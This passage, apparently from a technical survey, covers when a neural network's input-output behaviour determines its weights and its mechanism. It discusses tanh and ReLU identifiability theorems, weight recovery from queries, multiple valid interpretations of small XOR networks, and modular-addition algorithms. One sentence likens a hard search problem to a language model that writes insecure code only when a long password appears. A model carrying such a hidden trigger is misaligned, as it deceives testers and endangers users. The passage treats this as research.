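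The proof for high degrees uses a theorem that Donald Newman and Morton Slater published in 1979. If k polynomials are all nonzero and none is a constant multiple of another, their r-th powers are linearly independent whenever r is greater than k(k − 2), meaning that a weighted sum of them is zero only if every weight is zero. The squares of the four expressions in the rotation example are not independent, because the first two add up to the same thing as the other two. This can't happen at a high enough degree, so if two networks agree on every input, each unit in the last hidden layer of one must match a unit in the last hidden layer of the other, up to scale. Removing that layer and repeating the argument then matches the units in the earlier layers.

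In this way Finkel and colleagues proved that almost every deep network of this kind is identifiable up to renumbering and rescaling, provided that every layer before the output has at least two units and the degree is high enough. The degree they require is far above anything used in practice, and must exceed 2,053 if the widest hidden layer has ten units. Usevich and colleagues lowered the requirement to 19 for such a network, but their theorem for deep networks guarantees only that finitely many solutions remain. They also proved this weaker property for networks of squared units with at least two outputs, if no layer is wider than the one before it.

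One of the remaining exceptions involves two recognisably different procedures. Usevich and colleagues consider a network with outputs (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². One version squares x₁ and x₂, takes the sum and difference, and squares again. Another squares x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, then takes half the sum of the squares, which is x₁² + x₂², and half their difference, which is 2x₁x₂. Squaring these gives the first output and 4x₁²x₂², and subtracting 4x₁²x₂² from the first output gives the second. Every pair of consecutive layers in these networks would be identifiable on its own, but the whole network isn't. The weights in both versions are all 0, 1, −1 or simple fractions, which is typical of designed examples.

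### How far a result carries

Small changes to the architecture can also shrink the fibre, the set of weight settings that give the same function. If the activation function mixes several powers, as z² + z³ does, changing the output weights usually can't undo a rescaling of the input weights, because doubling the input weights multiplies one term by four and the other by eight. Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025), in *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, proved that for almost every polynomial activation of sufficiently high degree, a typical weight setting shares its function with only finitely many others. In convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of the input, no other setting gives the same function as a typical one.

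For networks with one hidden layer, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) described the exceptions exactly in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks*. If the network has no biases, then for almost any activation polynomial that is zero at zero and has high enough degree, the weights are identifiable up to renumbering the units, unless a unit is inactive or two units have the same input weights. A degree of 700 is enough for ten hidden units. The corresponding statement for deep networks still depends on a conjecture, except in special cases.

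In a network without skip connections, one can rescale or reorder the units of a hidden layer and undo the change in the next layer's weights. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, prevent this because they also carry the hidden values forward by a route that has no weights to adjust. Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn (2026), in *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable*, proved that in a network of squared units with skip connections, equal widths and no biases, the only remaining ambiguity for almost all weights is the sign of each unit's input weights. Each unit then has the same ambiguity as the single unit at the start of this section. For almost every activation polynomial of degree 5 or more, the network's input-output function determines the signs too, at any depth or width.

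So changing only a network's activation function or wiring can determine whether its exact outputs for every input are compatible with a single set of weights or a continuum of different mechanisms. A uniqueness or ambiguity result for one architecture is therefore poor evidence about another.

Several of these papers justify studying polynomials by their ability to approximate any continuous activation function. This argument holds for what a network can compute, but not for identifiability. Rescaling the units of a ReLU network leaves its function unchanged, while the same rescaling changes the function of a network with almost any polynomial activation, however closely the polynomial approximates the ReLU. The change shrinks as the approximation improves, so at finite precision an observer still cannot find the scale of the weights.

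## Proofs about networks: when complete input-output behaviour fixes the weights

Practical networks rarely use polynomial activation functions. Older ones mostly used tanh or the closely related sigmoid, and many newer ones use the ReLU. For tanh networks, exact outputs on all inputs fix almost every choice of weights up to trivial ambiguities. For ReLU networks with several hidden layers, exact outputs on all inputs fix some choices of weights up to trivial ambiguities but can fail to fix others, and neither set of weights has measure zero.

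### Tanh networks and their poles

In 1992 Héctor Sussmann studied networks with one hidden layer of tanh units and a single output, in which every hidden unit affects the output and no two could be replaced by one. He proved that the input-output function of such a network determines its weights, except that one can renumber the hidden units or reverse the sign of every weight attached to a hidden unit. Reversing the signs doesn't change the function because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t).

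Charles Fefferman extended the result to networks of any depth. Fefferman and Markel outline the proof in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, and Fefferman published it in full in 1994. The theorem assumes that no weight is zero, that the biases in each layer are non-zero and differ in absolute value, and that the weights from one unit to two units in the next layer are not in a simple ratio such as 1 to 2. Almost all choices of weights and biases meet these conditions. If two networks meet them and give the same output for every input, they have the same number of layers, the same number of units in each layer and, up to renumbering and sign reversal, the same weights and biases.

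The proof extends the network's function to complex inputs, where tanh has poles, points at which it becomes infinite. With a single input t, a first-layer unit with weight w and bias θ computes tanh((wt + θ)/2) in Fefferman's convention, and its poles are at

t = ((2m + 1)πi − θ)/w, for every whole number m.

These poles are equally spaced along a vertical line in the complex plane. For w = 2 and θ = 1, the line crosses the real axis at −0.5 and the poles are π apart. The poles therefore determine w and θ up to the trivial ambiguity, since reversing both signs gives the same poles.

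Close to each of these poles, the input to a second-layer unit becomes arbitrarily large, and infinitely many of that unit's poles accumulate at the same point. The poles of a third-layer unit accumulate at each of those in turn. The number of levels of accumulation therefore gives the number of layers, and the spacing of the poles within each cluster gives the weights. The condition on ratios rules out cases where the poles of two units together look like the poles of one, just as the odd and even numbers together make up the whole numbers.

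In phase retrieval, the Fourier magnitudes don't determine which root of each reflected pair belongs to the signal. The poles of a tanh network involve no such choice, so they determine the network essentially uniquely.

In practice, an observer can only feed in real inputs and would have to infer the poles from the real outputs. Tiny errors in those outputs can enormously change the inferred function at complex inputs. The theorem proves that the outputs contain the information but doesn't provide a usable way to extract it.

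### Reading the folds of a ReLU network

ReLU networks have no poles, but the graphs of their outputs consist of flat pieces joined along folds. A unit's output has a corner where its input crosses zero, and the slope of the network's output usually changes abruptly there. For a first-layer unit with weights w and bias b, the corner lies where w·x + b = 0, which is a straight line with two inputs and a hyperplane with more.

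Rolnick and Körding (2019) showed in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* how to recover a network from these folds. Suppose the first layer has units h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂), and one second-layer unit is max(0, 2h₁ + 3h₂ − 6). The first-layer folds are the two axes. Where x₁ and x₂ are both positive, the second-layer fold follows the line 2x₁ + 3x₂ = 6 from (3, 0) to (0, 2). Below the horizontal axis, h₂ is zero, so the fold turns and runs straight down from (3, 0). To the left of the vertical axis, h₁ is zero, so the fold runs straight left from (0, 2).

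A fold bends only where it meets the fold of a unit in an earlier layer, so the bends show the order of the layers. They also show the weights up to an overall scale, which is a trivial ambiguity. At (3, 0), the direction perpendicular to the fold changes from (2, 3) to (2, 0), so the weights on h₁ and h₂ are in the ratio 2 to 3.

The algorithm finds the folds by picking long lines through the input space and searching each one for points where the slope of the output changes. Around each point it makes more queries and fits a hyperplane, then checks whether the fold continues along that hyperplane far from the point. If it does, the fold belongs to a first-layer unit. If not, the algorithm follows the fold across the folds it already knows and measures each bend. It uses the bends in the second layer's folds to determine on which side of its fold each first-layer unit is active, because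 the first-layer fold alone is the same in either case.

Rolnick and Körding proved that this recovers the architecture and the weights, outside a set of measure zero, under two main assumptions. The slope of the output must change whenever the set of active units changes, and the folds of any two connected units must cross somewhere. If two folds never cross, the weight between the units may be impossible to determine. For example, if the earlier unit is never active when the later one is, a small change in that weight does not change any output.

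Rolnick and Körding tested the method on untrained networks, on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixels, and on networks trained to memorise arbitrary labels for 1,000 random points. It recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks, with very small errors, though it sometimes missed a small fraction of the second-layer weights. The number of queries needed to recover the first layer grew in proportion to the number of units in it. For networks whose layers all have the same width, they estimate that recovering the first layer takes only slightly more queries than the network has parameters.

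So training alone does not prevent recovery, at least in networks this small (in the first-layer tests, every hidden layer after the first had ten units). Rolnick and Körding acknowledge that adding noise to the outputs prevents recovery.

### Folds that cancel

Some ReLU networks have ambiguities that rescaling and renumbering can't explain. The simplest comes from the identity

max(0, x + b) − max(0, −x − b) − b = x,

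which holds for every number b. For x = 1 and b = 0, the two hidden units have the values 1 and 0. For b = −5, they have the values 0 and 4, and the output is 0 − 4 + 5 = 1 again. Both units have their fold at x = −b, and the two folds cancel exactly, so the output doesn't depend on where they are. Rescaling a unit never moves its fold, so this continuous family of networks is a separate ambiguity.

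Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved that with one hidden layer, this identity is the source of every ambiguity beyond the obvious ones, such as renumbering, rescaling and merging duplicate units. One of his examples has two inputs and three hidden units:

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) + max(0, −x₁ − 1) + max(0, −x₂ − 1) − 6.

Reversing the sign of everything inside the three ReLUs and changing the final −6 to −10 gives the same function. At the input (0, 0), all three hidden units are inactive in the first network and active in the second, but both outputs are −6. The example meets the geometric conditions that Rolnick and Körding use, so it must belong to their exceptional set. The two functions are equal because the three input weight vectors, (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), add up to zero, and almost any small change to the weights would break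 this equality.

With more layers, even the depth can be ambiguous. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, point out that

max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − x)) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

Both sides limit x to the range from 0 to 1, but the left side needs two hidden layers and the right side only one. To describe all such coincidences, Zhang and Bölcskei translate networks into formulas of a logic in which truth values range from 0 to 1. In this logic, "x or y" is min(1, x + y), "not x" is 1 − x, and ReLUs can compute both. Apart from degenerate cases, two networks agree on all inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the rules of the logic can turn one network's formula into the other's.

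One of these rules is that brackets don't matter in "x or y or z". One network could compute min(1, x + y) and then add z, while another computes min(1, y + z) and then adds x, with both limiting the total to 1. For the input (0.5, 0.3, 0.4), the intermediate value is 0.8 in the first network and 0.7 in the second, but both output 1. The two networks carry out different steps but give the same output for every input in the permitted range.

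These ambiguities apply only to particular weights. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) proves that, among a broad class of smooth changes to the weights, only rescaling and renumbering preserve a ReLU network's function whatever its weights are. The proof also covers convolutional networks and networks with skip connections.

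### Identifiable weights in most architectures

A uniqueness theorem compares a network with a set of other networks, and the theorem is weaker when that set is smaller. Rolnick and Körding's theorem compares a network only with others that satisfy the same geometric conditions. In 2020 Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved that some networks are unique among all generic ones if no layer is wider than the one before it. Grillo and Montúfar proved the strongest version, which compares a network with every possible choice of weights for the architecture. They showed that if the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, some network is identifiable and stays identifiable under every sufficiently small change to its weights.

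The proof constructs such a network. Within a chosen region of the input space, the folds of the first layer are nearly parallel and don't meet, and each second-layer fold crosses all of them. Later layers repeat the pattern inside smaller regions. Every layer has at least one active unit for each input in the chosen region, so no layer can shut off completely and hide the folds of earlier layers. The bends then determine the weights and the order of the layers, by Rolnick and Körding's argument. Small changes to the weights preserve all these features, so the set is open.

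That still leaves rivals with special weights, such as those whose folds cancel. Special weights form a set of lower dimension, so they can't produce every function in the constructed family. Removing the functions they do produce leaves an open set of networks with no rivals. Whether architectures with a layer of width one have identifiable weights is an open question, and Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some do not.

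The theorem also gives the functional dimension of these architectures, the number of independent ways small changes to the parameters can change the function. It equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit can be rescaled in one way that leaves the function unchanged. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 6 + 3 weights and 3 + 1 biases, or 13 parameters, so its functional dimension is 13 − 3 = 10.

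Grillo and Montúfar proved that further ambiguity can arise even in networks without redundant units, unlike in Sussmann's theorem. A network is minimal if no network of the same depth with fewer units can compute its function. They showed that an architecture has an open set of weights that give minimal networks but are not identifiable if it has at least two hidden layers, at least two units in every layer including the input and output, and at least four units in the last hidden layer.

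The ambiguity comes from two units in the last hidden layer that are active for every input. Suppose their values are u and v, and that one output uses u and another uses v. The units could instead hold u + v and v, and the first output could recover u by subtracting the second unit's value from the first's. Since all these values are positive, the ReLUs have no effect, and the outputs stay the same. Any small enough invertible mixing of the two units also works. These mixings form a four-dimensional family, and two of the dimensions are ordinary rescaling. The two units are similar to the squared units in the previous section, which could be rotated without changing their sum.

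The construction reduces the dimension of the function space by two, whereas removing any unit from the network would reduce it by at least three. Smaller networks can therefore compute only a negligible part of these functions. For the rest, every unit is necessary, but the outputs don't show whether a particular unit holds u or u + v.

### Hidden folds in three-layer networks

In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) found all the ambiguities of generic networks with two hidden layers and an output layer, when the first hidden layer is no wider than the input. Some arise because the second layer hides a fold made by the first.

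For example, let h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂) feed into a single second-layer unit, max(0, h₁ − h₂ − 1). That unit is active only when x₁ is greater than 1, where h₁ is already active, so the fold in h₁ at x₁ = 0 never appears in the output. Replacing h₁ with max(0, x₁ + 5) and changing the second-layer bias from −1 to −6 gives the same function. With a matching change to that bias, the first unit could switch on at any point up to x₁ = 1 without changing the output.

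Another change gives the first layer different features to detect. Let h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, −x₂), and leave the second layer as it was. The first unit now responds to the difference between x₁ and x₂ instead of x₁ alone, but the network's output is the same for every input. For the input (3, 1), the hidden values change from 3 and 1 to 2 and 0, and the second-layer unit still outputs 1. This change is possible only when the second layer has a single unit. With two or more, a hidden fold can move but cannot change direction.

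Whether a generic network of this type is identifiable depends only on the signs of the second layer's weights and biases. It is not identifiable in three cases. In the first, some second-layer unit has only negative weights and a negative bias, so it is never active. In the second, some second-layer unit has only positive weights and a positive bias, so it is always active. In the third, called a hidden fold, one first-layer unit has a positive weight to every second-layer unit, and all the other second-layer weights and biases are negative.

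Checking a deeper network's layers in pairs is not enough to show that the network is identifiable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues constructed a network with three hidden layers in which each consecutive pair is identifiable but all three together are not.

### "Almost every image" and "an open set of weights"

Hayes's theorem covers every image outside a set of measure zero. The theorem for deep ReLU networks guarantees only a non-empty open set of identifiable weights, which could be a tiny fraction of all possible weights. Random Gaussian weights fall in this set with positive probability, but that probability might be 99 per cent or one in a billion. If the architecture also meets the conditions for minimal networks that aren't identifiable, random weights have a positive probability of giving one of those too. For polynomial networks, the two outcomes can't both have positive probability,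 because if one generic choice of weights is identifiable, all generic choices are.

The sign rule lets us calculate the fraction of weights that are identifiable for some three-layer networks. Suppose that each sign is positive or negative with equal probability. In a network with two inputs, two units in the first hidden layer and one in the second, the second-layer unit has two weights and a bias, so there are eight possible sign patterns. Four of them make the network non-identifiable, so half of all weights are identifiable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove bounds that put the fraction between 99.0 and 99.5 per cent for networks with ten units in each hidden layer and at least ten inputs. For deep networks in general, nobody knows the volume of the identifiable set, and whether training leads to weights inside it is an empirical question.

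The exceptions also differ in how easily one can remove them. With exact data, a small random change to an ambiguous image almost certainly makes it unique. But a small change to a network with a hidden fold usually leaves the fold hidden, because the signs stay the same.

### What the theorems allow the observer

The theorems assume that the observer knows the type of network, can make unlimited queries with any inputs, and gets exact outputs. Real observers usually don't meet all of these conditions.

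Knowing the type of network is similar to having a support constraint in phase retrieval, because it excludes most of the other explanations of the data. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm can find how many layers and units a network has, but only if the network is a fully connected ReLU network or similar. If the system could be any computer program, it could compute the same outputs in other ways, so the outputs would determine only the function, not how it is computed.

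Restricting the inputs creates new ambiguities. If x is the brightness of a pixel between 0 and 1, then max(0, x + 2) and max(0, x + 3) − 1 are equal for every permitted input, because their folds lie outside the permitted range, at −2 and −3. Any unit that is active for every permitted input has the same ambiguity. The logical formulas for "x or y or z" also differ only outside the permitted range. For (1, 1, −1), adding x and y first gives 0, while adding y and z first gives 1.

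A finite test set can still be enough to detect small changes to a network's weights. With a functional dimension of 10, there are ten inputs on which, at suitable weights, every sufficiently small change other than a rescaling alters the network's output. But testing those inputs can't rule out a very different network that gives the same outputs on all ten. Grillo and Montúfar list identifiability from finite data as an open problem.

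Rounding makes weak folds hard to find. If a fold changes the slope by 0.001, the output differs by only 0.0001 at a distance of 0.1 from the fold, and rounding to three decimals will usually hide that difference. The difference is larger further away, but other folds may also change the output there.

Rounding also limits how many functions an observer can tell apart. Deng and colleagues proved that for networks with bounded weights, S parameters and H hidden units, the number of functions distinguishable at precision ε grows like (1/ε)^(S−H). For the network with 13 parameters and three hidden units, roughly 10⁶⁰ functions are distinguishable at six decimal places. Each output then has roughly a million possible values, so an observer needs at least about ten outputs to single out one function. If each output is only yes or no, the observer needs at least about 200.

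Labels can also lack the information needed to determine the weights. Suppose a classifier answers yes when its network's output is positive. The networks max(0, x) − 1 and max(0, x) − max(0, −x) − 1 then produce the same labels, with yes exactly when x is greater than 1, even though the first has a fold at x = 0 and the second is a straight line. With two or more inputs, labels show only the boundary between yes and no. The boundary can bend where it crosses a fold, so it contains some information about the weights, but it doesn't show folds it never meets.

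### When finding the answer takes too long

Even with exact outputs and a free choice of inputs, finding the weights in a reasonable time may not be possible. One example is a network with 50 inputs and a secret list of 50 zeros and ones. Two first-layer units per input limit that input to the range from 0 to 1, using the identity above. A single second-layer unit then computes max(0, ½ − D), where D is the sum of the absolute differences between the limited inputs and the secret list.

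The output is zero unless D is less than ½, and no input can be that close to two different lists. Each query therefore tests at most one of the 2⁵⁰ possible lists, about 10¹⁵, and an observer with no other information needs to try half of them on average. The network has only 101 hidden units, and its input-output function determines the list completely. Searching for folds along random lines wouldn't help, because the second layer is inactive almost everywhere, which keeps the first layer's folds from showing in the output. Testers would face the same problem with a language model that writes insecure code only when its prompt contains a long password.

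Learning a network is harder for an observer who can't choose the inputs. Rolnick and Körding note that it is hard in general to learn a network from its outputs on inputs drawn from a given distribution. The efficient methods they cite apply only to certain distributions and to networks with one or two layers.

Checking whether two networks are functionally equivalent can also be hard, even when all their weights are known. A ReLU network can be built to output zero unless its inputs satisfy every condition in a list of logical conditions. It is equivalent to a network that always outputs zero if no input satisfies them all. Deciding whether such an input exists is the satisfiability problem, for which no fast general method is known. The rules of Zhang and Bölcskei connect any two equivalent networks in a finite number of steps, but that number may be enormous. The problem is much easier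 for the three-layer networks that Gegenfurtner and colleagues classified. If the weights are generic, an algorithm can decide whether two of these networks are equivalent in a time that grows only as a power of their size.

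## Experiments on small networks that behave alike

The theorems in the last section are mostly about weights. Even someone who knows a network's weights may not know which algorithm it runs, because people can describe the same weights in different ways. Researchers have studied this problem using networks small enough, or tasks simple enough, that they could hold the behaviour fixed and examine the whole mechanism.

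### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A typical network had two hidden layers of three units each. They then searched for explanations using the two methods common in interpretability research.

One method looked for the circuit first. It listed the candidate circuits, which are the subsets of units and connections that lead from the inputs to the output, and ran each one as a network of its own with everything else deleted. A candidate passed if it still gave the right answer for every input. For each one that passed, the method then went through the units layer by layer and looked for logic gates that matched the units' values.

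The other method began with algorithms, written as formulas for XOR, and searched for units that could hold a formula's intermediate results. Each formula was tested by recording a unit's value on one input and inserting it while the network processed another. The formula passed if making the same swap in it always predicted the network's output.

In one XOR network, 85 circuits passed, with an average of 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total. For the second method, the researchers tried only two formulas on this network. Both passed, and together they fitted the network in 159 places. So the tests did not single out one circuit, one reading of a given circuit, one formula, or one location for a given formula.

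One circuit in a second XOR network has a full published list of readings, which shows how a single unit can be read in several ways. One of the network's second-layer units has a value below 0.151 when exactly one input is 1, between 0.151 and 0.397 when neither is, and above 0.397 when both are. Reading the unit as a logic gate requires a cutoff that divides these values into two groups. With a cutoff of 0.151, the unit tests whether the inputs are equal, and with a cutoff of 0.397, it tests whether both are 1. Each choice leads to a consistent reading of the whole circuit.

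Even with the cut at 0.397, two gates fit. On one reading, the unit receives its first signal from a unit that computes "not both" and its second from a unit that computes "neither". The gates "not the first signal" and "neither signal" differ only when the first signal is 0 and the second is 1. This never happens, because it would require both inputs to be 1 and neither input to be 1.

Among networks that had any explanations, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first method as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. The circuit-first counts are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of units.

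Changing the training had mixed effects on the number of explanations. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer, but the decline stopped at about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of passing circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the average number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network with 784 inputs to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can be joined to each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

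Knowing the missing phases would solve a crystallographer's phase problem. Full access to these networks did not single out one description of how they work, because many descriptions pass the tests that Méloux and colleagues took from the field. The weights are in a sense already a complete explanation of the outputs, but not one that people can follow. An interpretation replaces that explanation with a simpler one, and several simpler explanations may fit.

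### Three replies

Some of the counted differences look trivial. In the second XOR network, four of 56 formulas passed the intervention test. Two of the four use the same units and differ only in whether a unit signals "at least one input is 1" or "neither is", which amounts to swapping the names of 0 and 1. The other two differ in the same way, and both add a redundant check for whether at least one input is 1 after already computing XOR. The four algorithms are therefore arguably only two, which are themselves similar to each other.

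One reply is to make the criteria stricter, for example by preferring the smallest circuit. However, Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation, and in their experiments sparsity could not single out one explanation. They see more promise in causal abstraction, a theory that requires an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify causally whatever it leaves out. This would merge some of the rival explanations. For example, two first-layer units in the second XOR network both signal "at least one", so a formula can use either. An explanation that also had to cover the unused unit would include both, which would remove the choice between them but leave open where to cut a unit's range.

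Another reply is to apply several criteria at once, as Martina Vilas and colleagues recommend in a framework borrowed from cognitive neuroscience. This can help distinguish the two gates that always give the same output in normal operation. Copying the "neither" signal from a run with inputs 0 and 0 into a run with inputs 1 and 1 creates a combination of signals that normal operation never produces, and the unit's response then fits only one of the gates. But several formulas passed the intervention test when it was used alone, so adding other tests may narrow the list without reducing it to one.

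The third reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. It is good if it lets people predict and control the network, and two good ones can coexist, as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics do. In a recent dispute, some researchers argued that a popular intervention method can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. The method's defenders answered, among other things, that its explanations still let people predict and control behaviour. The pragmatic reply seems right for someone who only wants to predict outputs on familiar inputs. It is weaker for someone who plans to retrain or edit the network, because explanations that give the same outputs on all four XOR inputs can imply different results for the same edit.

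Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why.

### Phases inside a network that adds

In modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. A clock adds hours this way with p = 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The task has become a standard test for interpretability because trained networks solve it with Fourier components, each with a magnitude and a phase.

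Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the general method in 2023. The network represents each number as an angle on one or more circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a has the angle 2πka/p. Later layers combine the angles of a and b, and each candidate answer c gets the score

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), summing over the frequencies the network uses.

Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. With only one frequency, the best wrong answer would score almost as high. For p = 59 and k = 1, an answer off by one scores 0.994. With the frequencies 3, 17 and 44 together, the right answer scores 3 and the same wrong answer scores 0.69.

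In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced this method to individual units. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units on addition modulo p = 23. After training, each unit had a single frequency k and a phase φ. Its input weight for the number n was proportional to cos(ωn + φ), where ω = 2πk/p, and its output weight for the answer c was proportional to cos(ωc + 2φ).

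The reason for the doubling is easiest to see if the units square their input instead of applying a ReLU. The unit then adds the following to the score of c, up to a constant:

cos²(ω(a − b)/2) · [cos(ω(a + b − c)) + 2cos(ωc + 2φ) + cos(ω(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

Squaring doubles the input phase, and the output weight subtracts the doubled phase in the first term in the brackets, so this useful term doesn't contain φ. The other two terms are errors that depend on φ, and they cancel across units with the same frequency if the phases of those units are suitably spread.

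Three squared units are enough to make both error terms add up to zero. With phases of 0°, 60° and 120°, the angles 2φ are 0°, 120° and 240°, which are evenly spaced around the circle, and so are the angles 4φ. Shifting all three phases by the same amount, for example to 10°, 70° and 130°, gives exactly the same scores. The network's fibre therefore contains a circle of settings for each frequency, and the common phase cannot be inferred from the scores on any input. If all three units had the same phase, however, the errors would remain and affect the scores. The hidden common phase resembles the one in phase retrieval, where losing it is usually considered harmless. It matters more here to someone who wants to know what each unit responds to, because shifting it changes which inputs activate each unit most strongly.

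He, Wang and colleagues trained their network with ReLUs, but the same reasoning nearly applies. A ReLU outputs half its input plus half the input's absolute value, max(0, z) = (z + |z|)/2. When many units have evenly spread phases, the first term cancels out, leaving the absolute value. They confirmed this by swapping the activation function after training, without changing any weights. The network kept perfect accuracy with |z|, z² or z⁴. With z or z³, which preserve the sign of z, accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, the level of guessing. The useful part of the ReLU in this network is therefore the absolute value, which is also the operation that hides the sign from an observer in generalised phase retrieval.

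The factor cos²(ω(a − b)/2) does not cancel, so it affects the scores. If the network uses squared units and all 11 frequencies equally, then for a = 3 and b = 5 the right answer, 8, scores 10.5 in suitable units. The answers 6 and 10, which are twice a and twice b, score 4.75, and all the others score −1. To detect these extra peaks, an observer needs to see all the scores, not just the network's chosen answer.

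A network that performs poorly can also have most of an algorithm in place. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes ReLU networks trained on modular addition with so many wrong labels that the networks failed to generalise. Their input weights looked more like square waves than cosines, but the output phase was still the sum of the phases for the two inputs. The researchers extracted the phases from networks with 0.40 per cent accuracy and used them to build idealised networks that reached 95.8 per cent.

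### Clocks, pizzas and one algorithm

For a while, modular addition seemed to show that networks with the same accuracy could use different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two small transformers that added numbers modulo 59 with perfect accuracy. One had ordinary attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different inputs. The other had constant attention, so it simply added its inputs together.

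They concluded that the ordinary transformer used Nanda's method, which they called the Clock. It multiplies the coordinates of the two points to add their angles, giving the point on the circle at the angle of a + b. The other transformer used what they called the Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two points. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies towards 2, while the midpoint between 8 and 8 is at 8, on the opposite side. Both pairs add up to 4 (modulo 12), so the sum determines which line through the centre the midpoint lies on, but not which side of the centre. The network has to ignore the side, which it can do with absolute values.

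The Pizza fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is at the centre whatever their sum. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, even though the sums are different. Additional frequencies make up for this, because these pairs are not opposite on the corresponding circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, but with three circles it was 91.4 per cent.

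The two methods give different scores. The Pizza multiplies each cosine by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and the Clock does not. For single circles of the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. Zhong and colleagues also used an index that is 0 when a − b alone determines the score of the right answer. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the other network. A table of scores could therefore distinguish the two networks by behaviour alone, although a complete table of the 3,481 answers could not.

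Networks switched fairly sharply from one type to the other as the strength of attention varied, and some seemed to mix the two. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers in the study represented numbers on circles.

Later work has questioned whether these are two different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets one find a whole number below 91 from its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder leaves a set of evenly spaced candidates, and only one is in both sets.

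A unit with one frequency narrows down the candidates in a similar way, but without a sharp cutoff. For k = 17 and p = 59, numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours on the circle, because 17 × 7 = 119, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 59. A unit that is active for the answer 10 is therefore also active for 3 and 17, and more weakly for answers further around the circle. Units with other frequencies support other sets of answers, and the right answer is in all of them. According to the theory, the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p. For p = 59, its formula gives a probability of at least 90 per cent that five random frequencies are enough to put the right answer 0.5 ahead of every other answer.

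McCracken and colleagues tested this on ordinary networks and transformers with one to four layers. The number of frequencies grew roughly as predicted, and across a wide range of settings they could replace the units' values with fitted sine waves without losing accuracy. Without denying that the details differ, they compare the result to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of links, which is the same algorithm whether the programmer stores the waiting list as a queue or a linked list.

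Almost any two networks fit the same description if it is coarse enough. "It adds the numbers" describes every network that solves the task, including one that has memorised all the answers. The approximate remainder theorem is a more specific description, because it excludes memorisation and implies a prediction about frequencies that could have failed. But predicting which inputs are difficult for a network would still require knowing whether its scores depend on a − b.

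Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and dispute that the Clock occurs in practice. They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one of each type, and examined the values entering the ReLUs for a single frequency. If the Clock network had already added the angles, the points would lie on a circle. In both networks the points filled a disc, as averages of two points on a circle do. Two coordinates accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation.

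They also proved when to expect this. Suppose each unit's input is cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ′). If φ and φ′ are equal in every unit, the values form a disc. If they are unrelated, the values form a torus, which takes four coordinates to describe. Across hundreds of trained networks, both kinds of transformer almost always had nearly equal phases. A network that received the two numbers side by side, without first adding their representations, had unrelated phases, and its values formed a torus.

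Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this network as using the same kind of representation, because flattening the torus in a certain direction gives the disc. That is a decision about what counts as the same algorithm. The disc in the supposed Clock network, however, is evidence against one step of the original account, though it doesn't change the measured difference between the two networks' scores.

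### The same picture from different networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied networks whose entire behaviour can be shown in one image. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel draws the image. The values of each hidden unit also form an image, so one can see the whole computation.

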